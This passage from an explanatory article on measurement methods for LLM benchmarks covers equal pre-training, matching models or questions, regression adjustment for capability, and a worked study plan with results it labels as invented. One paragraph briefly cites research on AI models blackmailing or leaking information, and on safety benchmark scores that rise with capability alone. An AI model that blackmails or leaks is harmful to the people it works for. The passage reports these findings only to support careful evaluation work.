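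Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that when training makes base models' rankings agree, it does not do so by imposing a new order that has little to do with the original models. Ranking these models by how well they predicted ordinary text before the training gave an order similar to their benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78). For models that had already been through post-training, τ was only 0.51.

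The choice of benchmarks may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of problems during training, such as when more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. The models also differ in size by a factor of 200, and rankings agree more easily when models are very unequal than when they are close in ability.

Scores after equal training show which model would be best after adaptation, and Zhang and colleagues recommend them for choosing a model to train further. Someone who plans to use a model as it is still needs its ordinary score.

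The need for compute, training data and model access also limits the method. Training the 56 models in the earlier study took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, 25 times as long as testing them. Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the lack of data by preparing models with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set. This made the model rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark more similar. Because this preparation could adapt a model to the particular test questions, the paper also checks the results on held-out questions.

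### Matching models or questions

Researchers who can't retrain models can look for pairs that already match on the variable they want to hold constant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B. Comparing these two would hold benchmark performance roughly constant while size differed almost ninefold. But the smaller model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, so a difference in some other property could come from the training data rather than size.

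Matching models on a test score is also unreliable when the score is noisy. Suppose small models have an average true accuracy of 50% and large ones 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points within each group. A test of 150 questions adds random error of about 4 points. A researcher then pairs small and large models that both scored 60%.

The small models in these pairs are partly good and partly lucky, while the large ones are partly weak and partly unlucky. Their expected true accuracy is

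group average + reliability × (measured score − group average)

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences, here 8² / (8² + 4²) = 0.8. The small models' expected accuracy is 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58%, and the large models' is 70 − 0.8 × 10 = 62%. On a new test, the two groups' averages would move apart to about these values. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones.

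The pairs therefore still differ by 4 points in capability, and any property that depends on capability will seem to depend on size. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce this difference, but lengthening the test to 1,500 questions would reduce it to about half a point. Researchers can also match models on one test and use a second, independent test to check that they are equally capable.

Keeping only the questions that both models answered correctly, a common way to equalise difficulty, causes the same problem. Suppose a small model has a 90% chance of solving half the questions and a 10% chance of solving the rest. A large model has a 90% chance on seven eighths of them and a 10% chance on the rest, and the questions it finds hard are unrelated to those the small model finds hard. Both score 100% on the selected questions by construction. If they answer those questions again, the small model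 will get about 82% right and the large one about 89%, because more of the small model's correct answers were lucky.

Evaluators can avoid picking out lucky answers by selecting questions on some basis other than the results they are comparing. The difficulty ratings by Zhou and colleagues are suitable because they depend only on a question's content. It also helps to match questions on the same group's ratings of how unusual they are, because a model may solve a familiar question just by remembering a similar one from its training.

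Roytburg and colleagues replaced a judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. Because this matches answers by outcome rather than judges by average ability, the two models don't need to be equally capable. Mistakes in the outside standard used to determine outcomes can still make the match unequal.

### Adjusting for capability

When no good match exists, researchers can estimate how a property varies with capability and subtract that part. This requires a measure of capability, which *Safetywashing* built from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks. It put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for 71% of the variance in the scores. The paper then calculated the sum's rank correlation with scores on tests that developers use to measure safety.

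Two of these tests measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, which developers often treat as a sign of alignment. Scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades 80 conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models, both correlations were 0.62. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the researchers called anything below 0.40 low. A developer could therefore improve its scores on either test by making a model more capable, without making it safer in other respects.

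These figures are imprecise. If the Chatbot Arena figure came from all 26 models, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.8. When Wang and colleagues later tested more models, the negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened considerably.

A correlation with capability can reveal a possible confounder but can't remove it. The usual way to remove it is a regression such as

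property = a + b · size + c · capability + error

The coefficient b is the estimated effect of size among equally capable models. If size and capability have a correlation of ρ, the variance of b grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

compared with the case where they are unrelated and everything else is the same. The factor is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 for 0.8 and 10.3 for 0.95. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. At 0.95, capability already accounts for 90% of the variation in size, so the estimate rests on the few models that are unusually good or bad for their size.

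Suppose 12 models would give an estimate with a margin of error of ±2 points if size and capability were unrelated. If the two had a correlation of 0.95, the margin would be ±6.4 points, and restoring the original precision would take about 120 models. It is usually easier to look for models that break the pattern, such as small models with unusually good training.

Errors in the capability score also bias the regression. Suppose size has no effect of its own, and the property rises by one point for each standard deviation of capability. If true capability and size correlate at 0.95, and 90% of the variance in the capability score is real, the regression will on average give size a coefficient of 0.51. It therefore attributes about half the effect of capability to size, even with a fairly good test. As in the matched pairs, this happens because among models with equal scores, the larger ones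 tend to be more capable than their scores indicate.

### With or without equal capability

Even a perfect adjustment for capability may answer the wrong question, because asking whether larger models show more of a property is different from asking whether they show more of it than equally capable smaller models.

Suppose that a tenfold increase in model size adds 10 points of capability, and each point of capability adds 0.4 points of self-prediction. Size also adds 1 point of self-prediction in some other way. The total effect of size on self-prediction is 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5 points. Adjusting for capability leaves only 1 point, because size produces the other 4 by raising capability. A company that wants to know what it will get from a larger model should use the total effect, while the adjusted effect is the right one for a researcher testing whether self-prediction is more than a by-product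 of general competence.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same distinction when comparing models by age instead of size. Newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same compute, but they had no detectable advantage when all the models had equal task training. Reporting only one of these results could mislead readers.

Comparing equally capable models can also create a difference. A small model that matches a much larger one probably had better training data. If better data also improves self-prediction, then at equal capability small models will seem to have an advantage that has nothing to do with their size. Including data quality in the regression would solve this, but developers rarely publish enough about their data. The estimate at equal capability therefore has to assume that nothing other than size affects both capability and the property,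 while an estimate of the total effect of size doesn't.

Researchers should choose between these questions before looking at the results. Otherwise they can report whichever number better fits the story they expected.

### Planning a comparison from claim to report

Suppose a research group wants to test the claim that larger models know more about their own choices. It takes a small model and one with ten times as many parameters from each of eight families of open models. The models choose between two options in everyday dilemmas that have no right answer, and predict those choices.

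1. State the claim precisely, including which effect of size it concerns. Here the claim is about knowledge that a model has of itself and others lack. The outcome is therefore the self-advantage, as in the comparison of Llama and GPT-4o. The group decides that a change of less than 3 percentage points between small and large models would be negligible.

2. List the other factors that could affect the score, and the direction in which each would push it. Large models may make more predictable choices, be better at predicting any model, and make fewer formatting mistakes. All three would raise their accuracy at predicting themselves. Large models may also resemble one another more, which would help them predict each other and could hide an increase in the self-advantage.

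3. Choose a design that deals with the most serious of these. The group sorts the families into four pairs and uses the crossed design within each pair, separately for small and large models. Every model trains on the same number of examples of each target's choices, and the prompts, harness and scoring are the same for all. The group doesn't adjust for capability by regression, because the crossed design already allows for differences in predictive skill and the correlation with size would be very high.

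4. Run a pilot on questions that won't appear in the final test. The group finds that one small model picks the first option 96% of the time, so it reverses the order of the options in half the questions. It also finds that learning to predict has slightly changed the models' choices. It therefore records each model's choices again after this training, and trains and tests the other predictor on the new ones.

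5. Calculate the precision from the number of independent units. These are the four pairs of families, however many questions each model answers. If the change in self-advantage has a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs, the 95% margin will be about ±1.6 points. With only two pairs it would be ±9 points, and the study would not be worth running. The group also needs about 10,000 questions, because with far fewer, random error in the accuracies would push the standard deviation above 1 point.

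6. Fix the rules before the final test. If either model in a pair gives an unreadable choice, the group removes that question for both models and at both sizes. It will publish the number of removed questions for each model, and repeat the analysis with different exclusions to see whether they matter.

7. Report the raw scores alongside the adjusted ones. These are the invented results, averaged over the eight families:

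| | Small models | Large models | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when predicting own choices | 62.0% | 76.0% | 14.0 |
| Accuracy of always guessing the target's more common choice | 57.0% | 68.0% | 11.0 |
| Accuracy of the other model in the pair | 60.0% | 73.6% | 13.6 |
| Self-advantage, in points | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The large models predicted their own choices 14 points more accurately, which the group should report because it matters to someone who only wants good forecasts. But the other model in the pair improved almost as much. The self-advantage changed by 1.2, −0.6, 0.9 and 0.1 points in the four pairs, an average of 0.4 with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.7. This interval lies within the 3-point limit, so the group can report that the self-advantage hardly changed with size in these models.

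The group also reports that the two models in a pair made the same choice 71% of the time for small models and 72% for large ones. Greater similarity among the large models is therefore unlikely to have hidden an increase in self-knowledge.
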